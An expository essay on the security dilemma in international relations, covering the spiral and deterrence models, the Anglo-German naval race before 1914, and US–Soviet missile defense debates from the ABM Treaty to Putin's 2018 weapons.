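# The Security Dilemma and How Rivals Recognize Defensive Intent

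## How a defensive measure can frighten a rival

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, though neither wants to attack. The problem is older than the term, which comes from the study of international relations. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson of the British army wrote a memorandum on whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, a region near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He wrote that Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage" if it built and Russia did nothing, while Russia would gain "a considerable offensive advantage" if it built and Britain did nothing. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. Nicholson still thought this better than letting Russia build alone, and he favored extending the railway.

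Britain thus saw its own railways as defensive and Russia's as offensive. When the two empires divided Persia into spheres of influence some years later, Russia likewise sought assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British sphere. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quoted Nicholson's list of options and noted that it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

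The idea predates Jervis's article, the starting point for much of the later work. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no higher authority, each must worry about attack, so each gathers power. That power makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and the process has no natural stopping point because nobody in such a world can feel entirely safe. The British historian Herbert Butterfield had much the same idea at about the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that long after a war, the historian often finds a clash between two half-rights, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, where the people who fought it had seen only the enemy's sins.

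### Why peaceful states alarm each other

Jervis contrasted states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. States have no government above them to punish an attack, so each must judge its own danger and provide its own protection, and the means of protection are rarely as harmless as window bars. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's own shipping can also cut off another country's.

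A rival can roughly count ships, missiles and railways, but it cannot see intentions. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, use the philosophers' term for this, the "other minds problem". They add that weapons reveal little about intent, because a shield can help its owner attack if the owner also has a sword. Governments have argued over this point in the case of missile defense. Even a government that could prove itself peaceful today could not bind its successors, and a neighbor buying weapons that will last for decades has to consider what those successors might do.

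Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security dilemma" for the predicament of having to decide what a rival's arms mean and then how to respond. They use "security paradox" for the outcome in which two peaceful states make each other less safe. Many scholars use "security dilemma" for both, which Booth and Wheeler object to.

### The spiral model

In the spiral model, fear and misread defensive measures drive two states into growing hostility. Jervis set it out at length in a book of 1976, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Take two states, A and B, and let both be security-seeking states, meaning that each prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint. The spiral then runs like this:

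1. A is afraid of B, or merely unsure of it, and buys arms.
2. A knows that it has no plan to attack, and assumes that B knows this as well.
3. B does not know it. B sees the arms, cannot see the motive, and buys arms out of fear.
4. A wonders why anyone would arm against a state that threatens nobody. The only explanation it has left is that B is hostile, so it buys more.
5. B reasons about A in the same way, and each round confirms the last.

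A is right about its own motives, and its inference in step 4 follows from its assumptions. Its mistake is in step 2, where it holds a false second-order belief (a belief about what the other side believes).

The same arms buildup by B can lead A to very different conclusions, depending on how likely A thinks it is that a security-seeking B would be frightened of it. In a hypothetical example, A starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that B is expansionist, meaning that B would exploit a rival's restraint if it could. An expansionist B would certainly arm, while a security-seeking B would arm only if it were frightened. B then arms. If A is sure that a security-seeking B would not be frightened, A's estimate rises to 100 percent, because only an expansionist B would have armed. If A is sure that a security-seeking B would be frightened, the estimate stays at 20 percent, because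 both kinds of state would have armed. If A thinks there is an even chance that a security-seeking B would be frightened, the estimate rises to 33 percent.

The middle case matters because it means that A need not be acting foolishly. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) argued more generally that a spiral can start as soon as one side thinks the other might feel secure. In Jervis's earlier account, states that cannot read a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that this is illogical, because a government that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate of those motives.

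Governments sometimes wrongly assume that only an aggressor would fear their defensive measures. At US Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance, Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation which took the treaty as directed against it should recall the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis quoted the exchange because its reasoning treats any Soviet objection to the treaty as an admission of aggressive plans.

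In 2022 a NATO video again described the alliance as purely defensive, with no aggressive designs on Russia. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) argues that this might be factually correct and that Russia might still have had valid reasons not to take it at face value. That is a fair account of Russian fear, but it leaves open whether fear led Russia to invade Ukraine, since a state can be both frightened and expansionist.

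*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes based on Jervis's book, offers a psychological explanation for why experienced officials assume that a rival knows their good intentions. People underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, attribute it to circumstances the other side created, and then suppose that the other side sees it the same way. Schoolbooks add to the misunderstanding by leaving out the injuries a nation has done to others, so a neighbor that remembers them seems malicious.

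### The deterrence model

In the rival account, the deterrence model, conflict comes from an expansionist state that meets too little resistance. In the MIT notes' version, a state makes a concession, hoping for better behavior. The other side concludes that its threats worked, so it makes more demands, backed by more threats. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the other no longer believes it and pushes too far, and the result is a war that neither side expected.

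The two models recommend opposite policies because they assume different kinds of rival. Threats contain a greedy rival but make a frightened one more afraid, and conciliation calms a frightened rival but encourages a greedy one. Glaser (2024), writing in *Fear Factor* with China and Russia in mind, notes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that for an insecure one "the solution is not so simple". A government that misjudges its rival in either direction makes things worse. Although Jervis was interested in spirals, he was also clear about the danger of mistaking a greedy state for a frightened one. Partly because of what the British believed about the causes of the First World War, they were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and they treated an aggressor as an insecure defender of the existing order.

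Second-order beliefs also affect how an aggressor interprets a concession. According to the MIT notes, an aggressor usually knows that it is one and assumes that you know it too, so it takes any concession for weakness. But some aggressors do not know it, such as Germany under Wilhelm II, which the notes describe as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. Conciliation may be the safer course even with an aggressor of this kind, because it will not suppose that it has frightened you into giving way.

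### What each kind of state wants

Two games illustrate the difference between the two kinds of rival. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is worth less to him. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. The table ranks the outcomes for a state choosing between restraint and arming.

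| Outcome | Security-seeking state (stag hunt) | Expansionist state (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | Best | Second |
| It arms, the rival does not | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| The rival arms, it does not | Worst | Worst |

The columns differ only in the top two rows, which show how a state would respond to a rival's restraint. Once both sides are arming, a frightened state and a greedy one want the same thing, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their behavior.

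A state that wants only security may arm even when it thinks its rival is probably peaceful. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) give such a state a payoff of 1 if both sides show restraint, 0 if both arm, *g* if it arms alone and −*l* if it is caught unarmed, with *g* below 1 and *l* above 0. An expansionist rival always arms. If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2, and the state expects any security-seeking rival to hold back, restraint is the better choice only while the chance of facing an expansionist is under 20 percent. Above that, the state arms even though it would much rather have peace. If the loss from being caught unarmed falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 50 percent. This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states that can survive being exploited can be more trusting.

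A state may arm even without suspecting its rival's character. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) models two states that are unsure whether military technology favors attack, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defense, which puts them in a stag hunt. Each gets a private, slightly noisy reading of the technology, with higher readings favoring defense. A state arms if its reading is low enough to clearly favor attack. A state whose reading is just above that threshold knows that the other's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees about an even chance that the other will arm. In the model, those odds make restraint too risky, so it arms too. This raises the threshold slightly, and the same reasoning applies again at each new threshold without end. Both states therefore arm however strongly their readings favor defense, even when each is certain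 that the other is trustworthy and certain that the other trusts it in turn, because some doubt remains at a higher level of their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

No real cabinet reasons through an infinite chain of beliefs about its rival's beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deeper fears about how their counterparts see them. Their result also depends on arming being the safer choice when the rival is equally likely to arm or not. Still, letting one side send messages before the choice changed nothing in their model, and letting both sides talk did not help in many situations.

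### Jervis's four worlds

The severity of the security dilemma depends on the weapons involved, and Jervis reduced this to two questions. The first is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the means available, which is called the offense-defense balance. The second is whether an observer can tell weapons and postures meant for defense from those useful for attack, which is called distinguishability. The answers combine to give four possible worlds.

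| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell the postures apart** | Even a peaceful state must buy an aggressor's weapons and has reason to strike first, so arms races and wars come easily. | Arms still alarm the neighbor, but they protect their owner more than they endanger anyone else, so peaceful states can usually coexist. |
| **Observers can tell the postures apart** | Peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still succeed. | Peaceful states buy defenses, aggressors give themselves away by buying something else, and conquest is hard. |

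The balance between offense and defense affects whether an arms race slows or accelerates. If 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of offense, a state can offset a rival's extra 100 million dollars with 50 million, the rival can offset that with 25 million, and the race gradually ends. If it takes a dollar and a half, the spending rises from 100 million to 150 million to 225 million and keeps growing. Crises depend on a related factor, whether forces already in the field do better by striking first or by waiting.

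Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but states with fortifications usually also have armies that could attack. Europe before 1914 looked to him much like the top left, but he thought it would have been in the bottom right, the safest of the four, if its leaders had understood their existing technology. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and France and Germany could each have made their frontiers nearly impregnable. Europe was dangerous because its leaders believed instead that the attacker would win quickly, and planned accordingly.

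Rivals can also interpret the same event differently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems that people tend to lump together: mistrust, which is doubt about what the rival wants; misperception, which is seeing its action wrongly; and misunderstanding, which is not knowing what the rival saw or how far it trusts you. They use Taiwan as an example. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a major escalation. When China's defense minister vowed that year to fight "to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, the Americans saw this as an escalation, but the Chinese maintained that he had only restated their position.

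Scholars disagree about how often such misunderstandings lead to real conflict between states that both want peace. Andrew Kydd, who did much to formalize the spiral model, concluded from a model of a single encounter that spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky modeled repeated encounters in which neither side can see what the other has seen, and found that conflict between such states can remain quite likely even when misperceptions become very rare.

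Butterfield and Herz, who first described the problem, disagreed about whether leaders can do anything about it. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that adversaries could come to understand each other's fear. Theory alone will not settle the disagreement. That requires studying actual rivalries, with evidence from both capitals where it exists, to find out what each side knew about the other's beliefs.

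## The Anglo-German naval race before 1914

Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary from 1905 to 1916, argued in his 1925 memoirs that arms had done much to cause the First World War. He thought each side had seen the other's arms purchases as hostile acts, which sped up the arms race and hardened the alliances. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite his account and call the run-up to the war a classic example of a spiral. The naval race between Britain and Germany is a good test of that claim because both governments' papers have long been open and many historians think Germany wanted more than safety.

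### The ships

In the 1890s Germany had a strong army and a small navy. Britain had the world's largest navy, and since 1889 it had aimed to match the next two fleets combined, which then meant those of France and Russia. Alfred Tirpitz, who took over the German navy office in 1897, persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to fix the size of the fleet by law. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38.

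Tirpitz gave a defensive reason for the ships, which he called the risk theory. He argued that Germany did not need to equal the Royal Navy, only to have a fleet strong enough that Britain would not attack, because even if it won it would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. In June 1897 he had privately told Kaiser Wilhelm II that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea, and that the fleet should be at its strongest between Heligoland and the Thames. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the two laws set out an expansion "under anti-British auspices", driven by the wish to make Germany a world power. A fleet meant to deter Britain and a fleet meant to coerce it would both have consisted of battleships in the North Sea, so it was impossible to tell from the ships alone which kind Germany was building.

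Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier British battleships had carried four, and it was faster than any of them. It made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a more equal start. The table shows how many ships of the new type each government ordered, including both battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers, but not the three ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

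| Program year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |

British orders jumped in 1909 because of a scare. Germany had amended its naval law the year before and begun ordering four ships a year. In March 1909 British ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 if it was secretly building ahead of schedule. The Admiralty wanted six ships that year, the economizers in the cabinet offered four, and the opposition demanded eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government ordered four, then four more in July. Germany had only nine in the spring of 1912. Tirpitz had placed contracts for two ships early, which he said was to keep prices down, and the British took this as the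 start of a secret acceleration.

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the war secretary, went to Berlin to seek an agreement to slow the naval race. Tirpitz had another bill ready, which would add three battleships and keep more of the fleet manned all year. The Germans offered to delay the extra ships if Britain promised to stay neutral if Germany became involved in a war. Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The two sides reached no agreement, and the Reichstag passed the bill that spring. While Haldane was in Berlin, Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, told an audience in Glasgow that a navy was a necessity to Britain and more of a luxury to Germany, and German newspapers took this as an insult. In March he announced that Britain would keep a lead of 60 percent in dreadnoughts and lay down two for every one that Germany added to its program.

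By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service and Germany had 17. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany could not raise the revenue to keep up, and a growing number of critics inside and outside the government wanted to put the army first again.

### Crowe and Sanderson

Officials in the British Foreign Office disagreed about Germany's intentions. On January 1, 1907, Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk there, finished *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe, 1907), which reviewed twenty years of dealings with Berlin. Historians still disagree about the paper. Crowe came from Leipzig, had a German mother and went to school in Germany, and his wife's uncle later became chief of the German naval staff.

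Crowe was one of the few British officials to concede that the state supreme at sea would naturally inspire jealousy and fear everywhere, since sea power reaches every country with a coast. But he thought Britain had escaped a hostile coalition by trading freely and protecting the independence of weaker nations, so that other countries would rather see Britain rule the sea than anyone else.

Crowe offered two explanations of German conduct. Either Germany was aiming at mastery in Europe and at sea, or it had no clear plan and was pushing its trade and influence wherever it could. He saw a flaw in the first explanation, because a government with such a plan would have kept Britain friendly until its fleet was ready, and Germany had spent years picking quarrels. He decided that Britain did not need to know which explanation was right. Germany could adopt such a plan at any time, and it would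 be just as dangerous if it became dominant without one. Whatever its aims, he wrote, Germany would be "wise to build as powerful a navy as she can afford".

Crowe's advice was milder than his reputation suggests. He thought Britain should not tell Germany to stop building warships, because an independent state decides such things for itself and an order would only make Germany more determined. Britain should instead lay down two ships for every German one, make clear that it did not oppose Germany's peaceful growth, and refuse one-sided concessions. Crowe compared Germany to a blackmailer who comes back for more each time the victim pays. He thought France had behaved in much the same way until Britain faced it down in 1898 at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and that it had since become a friend. His advice follows the deterrence model, although he had declined to reach a conclusion about Germany's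 motives.

Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, wrote a reply to Crowe's memorandum dated February 21. *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1928) prints the reply with Crowe's comments in the margin. Sanderson reviewed the same quarrels and found the Germans rude and grasping, but much less sinister than Crowe had described. Germany had been a Great Power for only 35 years, he pointed out, and it felt constantly insecure because it had powerful, discontented neighbors to the east and west.

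Sanderson then wrote that to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. He thought a country that saw a menace in every change was hardly less open to criticism than one that saw an opportunity in it. He cited the Boer War, when British warships had seized three German mail steamers almost at once and searched two of them from top to bottom without finding anything. Britain, he argued, would have called this intolerable if it had happened to British ships. The seizures also helped Tirpitz, who was putting his second navy bill to the public that winter.

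Crowe disputed Sanderson's account of one incident after another, but none of his marginal comments addresses Sanderson's comparison of the British Empire to a giant. Sanderson advised bargaining frankly with Germany and letting it expand where no important British interest stood in the way, and Crowe noted that he had said practically the same. The two men differed less over policy than over whether Germany could have genuine reasons to be afraid.

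Grey sent Crowe's paper to the prime minister and four other ministers, including Haldane, and called it "most valuable". Charles Hardinge, Sanderson's successor, told Grey he did not intend to do anything more with the reply, and the Foreign Office did not print it until September 1908. According to Classics of Strategy, an online collection of essays, some scholars think Crowe foresaw the conflict and went unheeded, while others think he helped cause it by making hostility to Germany an official habit.

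### What the ships should have told London

The disagreement comes down to a number that nobody in London wrote down, which is how likely a peaceful Germany would have been to build a fleet. Suppose that Britain starts by giving Germany a 30 percent chance of being expansionist, and that an expansionist Germany would build with probability 0.9. Call the probability that a peaceful Germany would build *b*. Once Britain sees ships, the chance that Germany is expansionist becomes

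(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *b*).

If Britain assumes that a peaceful Germany knows it is safe, *b* is low, say 0.1, and the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent. If Britain accepts that a peaceful Germany may be afraid and sets *b* at 0.7, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36 percent. The two cases differ only in Britain's second-order belief.

| What Britain assumes about a peaceful Germany | *b* | Chance that Germany is expansionist, if it builds | If it does not build |
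|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that it is safe | 0.1 | 79% | 5% |
| It is as likely to be afraid as not | 0.4 | 49% | 7% |
| It is probably afraid | 0.7 | 36% | 13% |
| It would build as readily as an aggressor | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

The gap widens with each program. If Britain treats three rounds of building as separate pieces of evidence, the figure in the top row rises to more than 99 percent and the figure in the third row to only 48 percent.

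Crowe belongs in the bottom row. He wrote that Germany would be wise to build whatever its aims, so he could not infer those aims from the building, and he rested his argument on what the fleet could do. Grey was nearer the top. As Jervis recounts, he told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". But the British fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade without reaching Berlin, and Jervis notes that the Germans knew this very well.

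The Germans feared something worse, a surprise British attack on their fleet. In 1807 Britain had attacked neutral Denmark and carried off its fleet from Copenhagen. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly that the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had time to read in the newspapers that war had begun. Early in 1907, about when ministers were reading Crowe, a rumor that the British fleet was on its way caused a panic in Kiel, the main German naval port. This makes 0.7 a more reasonable guess than 0.1.

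Seeing Germany build ships should also have changed how likely Britain thought it was that a peaceful Germany would be afraid. In the second row, a peaceful Germany is as likely to be afraid as not, and builds with probability 0.7 if afraid and 0.1 if not. If Germany is peaceful, the probability that it is afraid therefore rises from 50 to 88 percent after it builds. A careful observer becomes more suspicious of Germany, but also more inclined to think that if Germany is peaceful, Britain has frightened it.

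### When rational states spiral

Andrew Kydd fully modeled this reasoning in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In his model, each of two states is either greedy or security-seeking. Each also receives private, unreliable intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. Both are therefore unsure what the other wants and what the other believes about them. They can arm at the start and can attack then or later. The model assumes an advantage to striking first, because without one, two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

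A spiral starts when fearful security seekers arm and trusting ones do not. Arming is then real evidence of greed, so two peaceful but frightened states can make each other more suspicious without the psychological bias that earlier writers had blamed. A trusting state can also reverse the process by not building, which shows that it is a trusting security seeker. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race and a war would be expensive, are especially likely to hold back to show this.

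Restraint has to carry some risk to show peaceful intent, because otherwise a greedy state would copy it. The Kaiser tried talk instead, claiming in a 1908 *Daily Telegraph* interview that his fleet was for use against Japan. Kydd notes that such preposterous claims only made relations worse. Germany had to worry about France and Russia on land and its budget was under strain, so by Kydd's reasoning it was a good candidate for restraint. It kept building until 1912, which is some evidence that its aims were not purely peaceful, though Tirpitz had not expected to lose the race when he started it.

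### Fear or expansion?

Many historians reject the view that Britain and Germany were both acting out of fear. The best known, Fritz Fischer, argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, hoped to become a world power and went to war willingly. But as Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, to refute the spiral model a critic must show not only that Germany wanted war, but also that insecurity was not the reason.

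On December 8, 1912, the Kaiser met his military and naval chiefs after learning that Britain would not let Germany crush France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war "the sooner the better", and Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half. The meeting is less decisive evidence of a planned war of expansion than Fischer thought, because Moltke was in a hurry over Russia's growing strength, and a frightened state may want a preventive war for the same reason.

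Better evidence comes from moments when Germany had less to fear. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and France was not ready for one. Germany used the chance to threaten France over Morocco and force out its foreign minister, but it did not attack. Frank Lascelles, the British ambassador in Berlin, reported in 1907 that the Kaiser had kept the peace for nineteen years although he could have had a war if he had wanted one. Crowe wrote beside this that the Kaiser had not been reasonably certain of winning. Lascelles was right that a determined conqueror would probably have attacked in 1905. Still, a state that wanted only security had no need to humiliate France when France was weakest.

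Germany's response to British restraint offers another test. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 cut Britain's orders from four ships a year to two by 1908. It also wanted to discuss arms limits at the 1907 peace conference at The Hague, but Germany refused. Germany then went up to four ships a year. These responses suggest that Germany had expansionist aims, but they are not conclusive. Britain was still well ahead in ships, so the cuts put it at little risk. It had also settled its disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in August 1907, which looked like encirclement in Berlin.

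The terms Germany demanded from Haldane are also evidence against the purely defensive reading. If its leaders had feared only a British attack, the promise Britain offered would have reassured them. They wanted Britain to stay out of a war on the continent, which would have protected Germany from a coalition but also left it free to defeat France.

Tirpitz seems to have wanted the fleet for both security and expansion. He told the Kaiser in September 1899 that once the fleet was ready, Britain would lose the wish to attack and would concede enough influence at sea for Germany to carry out a great overseas policy. Glaser argues that the spiral and deterrence models both overlook rivals that are greedy and insecure at once, and that such rivals may call for a different policy from the one either model recommends. Imperial Germany fits that description better than it fits Fischer's account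 of a state bent on conquest or the spiral model's account of a state seeking only security. To support either of those accounts over Glaser's, a historian would need private papers showing what German leaders would have wanted the fleet for if they had been sure Britain would never attack. If they would have given up the ships, fear was the main motive.

### The belief in quick offensives

The naval race did not itself start the war, which began with a crisis in the Balkans two years after Germany had slowed its naval construction. Some scholars attribute the crisis's escalation to the European general staffs' belief that an attacker would win quickly.

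Stephen Van Evera called this "the cult of the offensive" in a 1984 article. He argued that it made states want more territory as a buffer, tempted them to use a small military lead before it disappeared, and made them fear that mobilizing last would be fatal. Germany's war plan, for example, required an immediate attack on France through Belgium before Russia was ready to fight, so when Russia began to mobilize in July 1914, the Germans felt they could not wait. The invasion of Belgium then brought Britain into the war.

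In the same issue of *International Security*, Jack Snyder argued that armies held this belief, even though their own weapons favored the defender, because offensive plans served their interests. Such plans justified larger forces, gave officers prestige and kept civilians out of war planning. German civilians already had little control over their army.

Scott Sagan objected in 1986 that the offensive war plans of 1914 had good strategic reasons, because the great powers had allies to protect. If Germany had defended only its own borders, Russia could have concentrated its forces against Austria-Hungary. If Russia had done the same, Germany could have crushed France. Each power had to be able to attack to save its ally. If every army had been purely defensive, an aggressor might have been able to defeat its victims one at a time.

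Sagan's point weakens Snyder's account of where the plans came from more than it weakens Van Evera's account of their effects, because an army that has to attack to save an ally still pressures its neighbors to move first. A German army built to rescue Austria-Hungary would have looked much the same to France or Russia as one built for conquest.

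## Missile defense from the 1960s to Golden Dome

Washington and Moscow have quarreled over missile defense since the 1960s, and Beijing has joined in, even though an interceptor that can hit only incoming missiles should be the easiest weapon to recognize as defensive. They quarrel because no state can protect its cities from a full nuclear attack by a major power. Each relies instead on deterring an attack by being able to destroy the attacker afterwards, and missile defense could also stop some of that retaliation.

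### What a small shield can do

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival's shield can stop 90. If the state launches all of them, 910 get through, and the shield makes little difference. Now suppose the rival strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground. The state retaliates with the remaining 100, and only 10 get through.

| Warheads lost in the rival's first strike | Left to retaliate | Get through the shield | Share the shield stops |
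|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 910 | 9% |
| 500 | 500 | 410 | 18% |
| 800 | 200 | 110 | 45% |
| 900 | 100 | 10 | 90% |

Ten warheads could still kill millions of people, so no sane government would start a war because it had a shield like this. But in a crisis, a government may think war is coming anyway. The owner of the shield would then do far better by striking first. The other state knows this, so it has reason to launch before it loses its warheads.

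The owner of a missile defense has no plan to attack, so it tends to think about the top row of the table and cannot see why anyone would object, but its rival has to plan for the bottom row. An owner that does not realize this holds the kind of false second-order belief that starts a spiral.

Some of the rival's possible responses look much more threatening than others. To get 100 warheads through again, the rival needs 190 to survive a first strike, because the shield intercepts 90. If a first strike always destroys nine in ten, the rival must start with 1,900 warheads, and the 900 new ones will alarm the shield's owner. The rival could instead pack nine convincing decoys with each warhead. The shield would then waste most of its shots, and about 91 of the 100 surviving warheads would get through. Moving 90 of the original 1,000 warheads to submarines that nobody can find would also get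 91 through, without adding any warheads.

### Glassboro and the ABM Treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explain why the interceptors worried him. McNamara said that the United States had to be able to retaliate after a Soviet attack. If the Soviet Union defended its cities, the Americans would add missiles until they could get through, and both countries would spend heavily and end up less safe.

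By McNamara's later account, Kosygin turned red and answered that defense was moral and offense was immoral. He had made the same argument in London in February 1967, when he told reporters that an antimissile system was meant to save lives. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and the United States now had several times as many long-range warheads. Kosygin knew why his country wanted interceptors and seems to have assumed that the Americans knew it too.

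In September 1967, McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco that blamed the arms race on a cycle of action and reaction. In the same speech, he announced that the United States would build a thin missile shield of its own, aimed at China, which had tested its first hydrogen bomb six days before the Glassboro meeting. In 1969, Richard Nixon switched the shield's main task from protecting cities to protecting missile silos. This matters for the arithmetic above because guarding a state's silos lets more of its warheads survive a first strike but does not protect its cities from retaliation.

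From 1970 the Americans also fitted missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target, partly to overwhelm Soviet interceptors. The Soviet Union did the same within about five years. These weapons turned out to be better than any before them at destroying missiles in their silos, since one missile could now threaten several, and this made a first strike more attractive.

Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help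 guide interceptors. Each side would monitor the other's compliance by satellite, and either could withdraw on six months' notice.

The shield each country was permitted was about as big as the one in the illustration, but it could cover only one area, and both countries had warheads at sea that a first strike would miss. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow. The United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota, finished the site in 1975 and closed it within months.

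The treaty's best-known violation involved its rule on radars. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. According to later Russian accounts, it was an ordinary early-warning radar, built inland because a site in the far north would have cost too much. The rule had helped American observers detect a forbidden radar, but it also led some people to conclude wrongly that the radar was the start of a nationwide shield.

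### Reagan's offer to share

On March 23, 1983, Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied interceptors and beam weapons on the ground and in space. Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that if nations paired defenses with offensive systems, others might see them "as fostering an aggressive policy", and he said nobody wanted that.

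Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, replied in *Pravda* four days later. He pointed out that the United States was also improving its offensive missiles, and argued that the shield was therefore part of a bid to be able to strike first and escape retaliation. Andropov was judging the shield and the missiles together, as Reagan had said people would.

Reagan responded by offering to share the shield with the Soviet Union. He raised the idea within days of his speech, repeated it during the 1984 election campaign, and made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev in person. Gorbachev did not believe him. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he said that the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery, and that handing over their most advanced military technology would amount to a second American revolution.

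Reagan seems to have meant the offer, though many of his officials did not expect to carry it out. Even a sincere offer gave little reassurance, since the system did not exist and some later president would have to honor the promise. Reagan also gave up nothing by making it, so a president who wanted a first-strike capability could have made the same offer.

Sharing would not have solved the problem anyway. If both states in the illustration had 1,000 warheads and the same shield, whichever struck first would still face only 10 in return, so both would have a reason to strike first, where before only one did. Shields are safe to share only if hardly any missiles are left. Reagan did propose abolishing ballistic missiles, with the shield as insurance against cheating, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up its missiles while the Americans perfected their defenses. Gorbachev asked Reagan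 to confine the program to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

The program never came near Reagan's goal. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze said a shield would be worth building only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat it. No design met both conditions. Soviet scientists had reached a similar view of the costs and advised their leaders to respond with decoys and other cheap countermeasures instead of copying the system.

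### After the treaty

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He wanted defenses against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but never entered into force.

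The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Because it would fire several at each warhead, they could stop perhaps a dozen warheads, while Russia had well over a thousand ready to launch. In March 2018 Putin nevertheless presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included a maneuvering glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean out of interceptors' reach.

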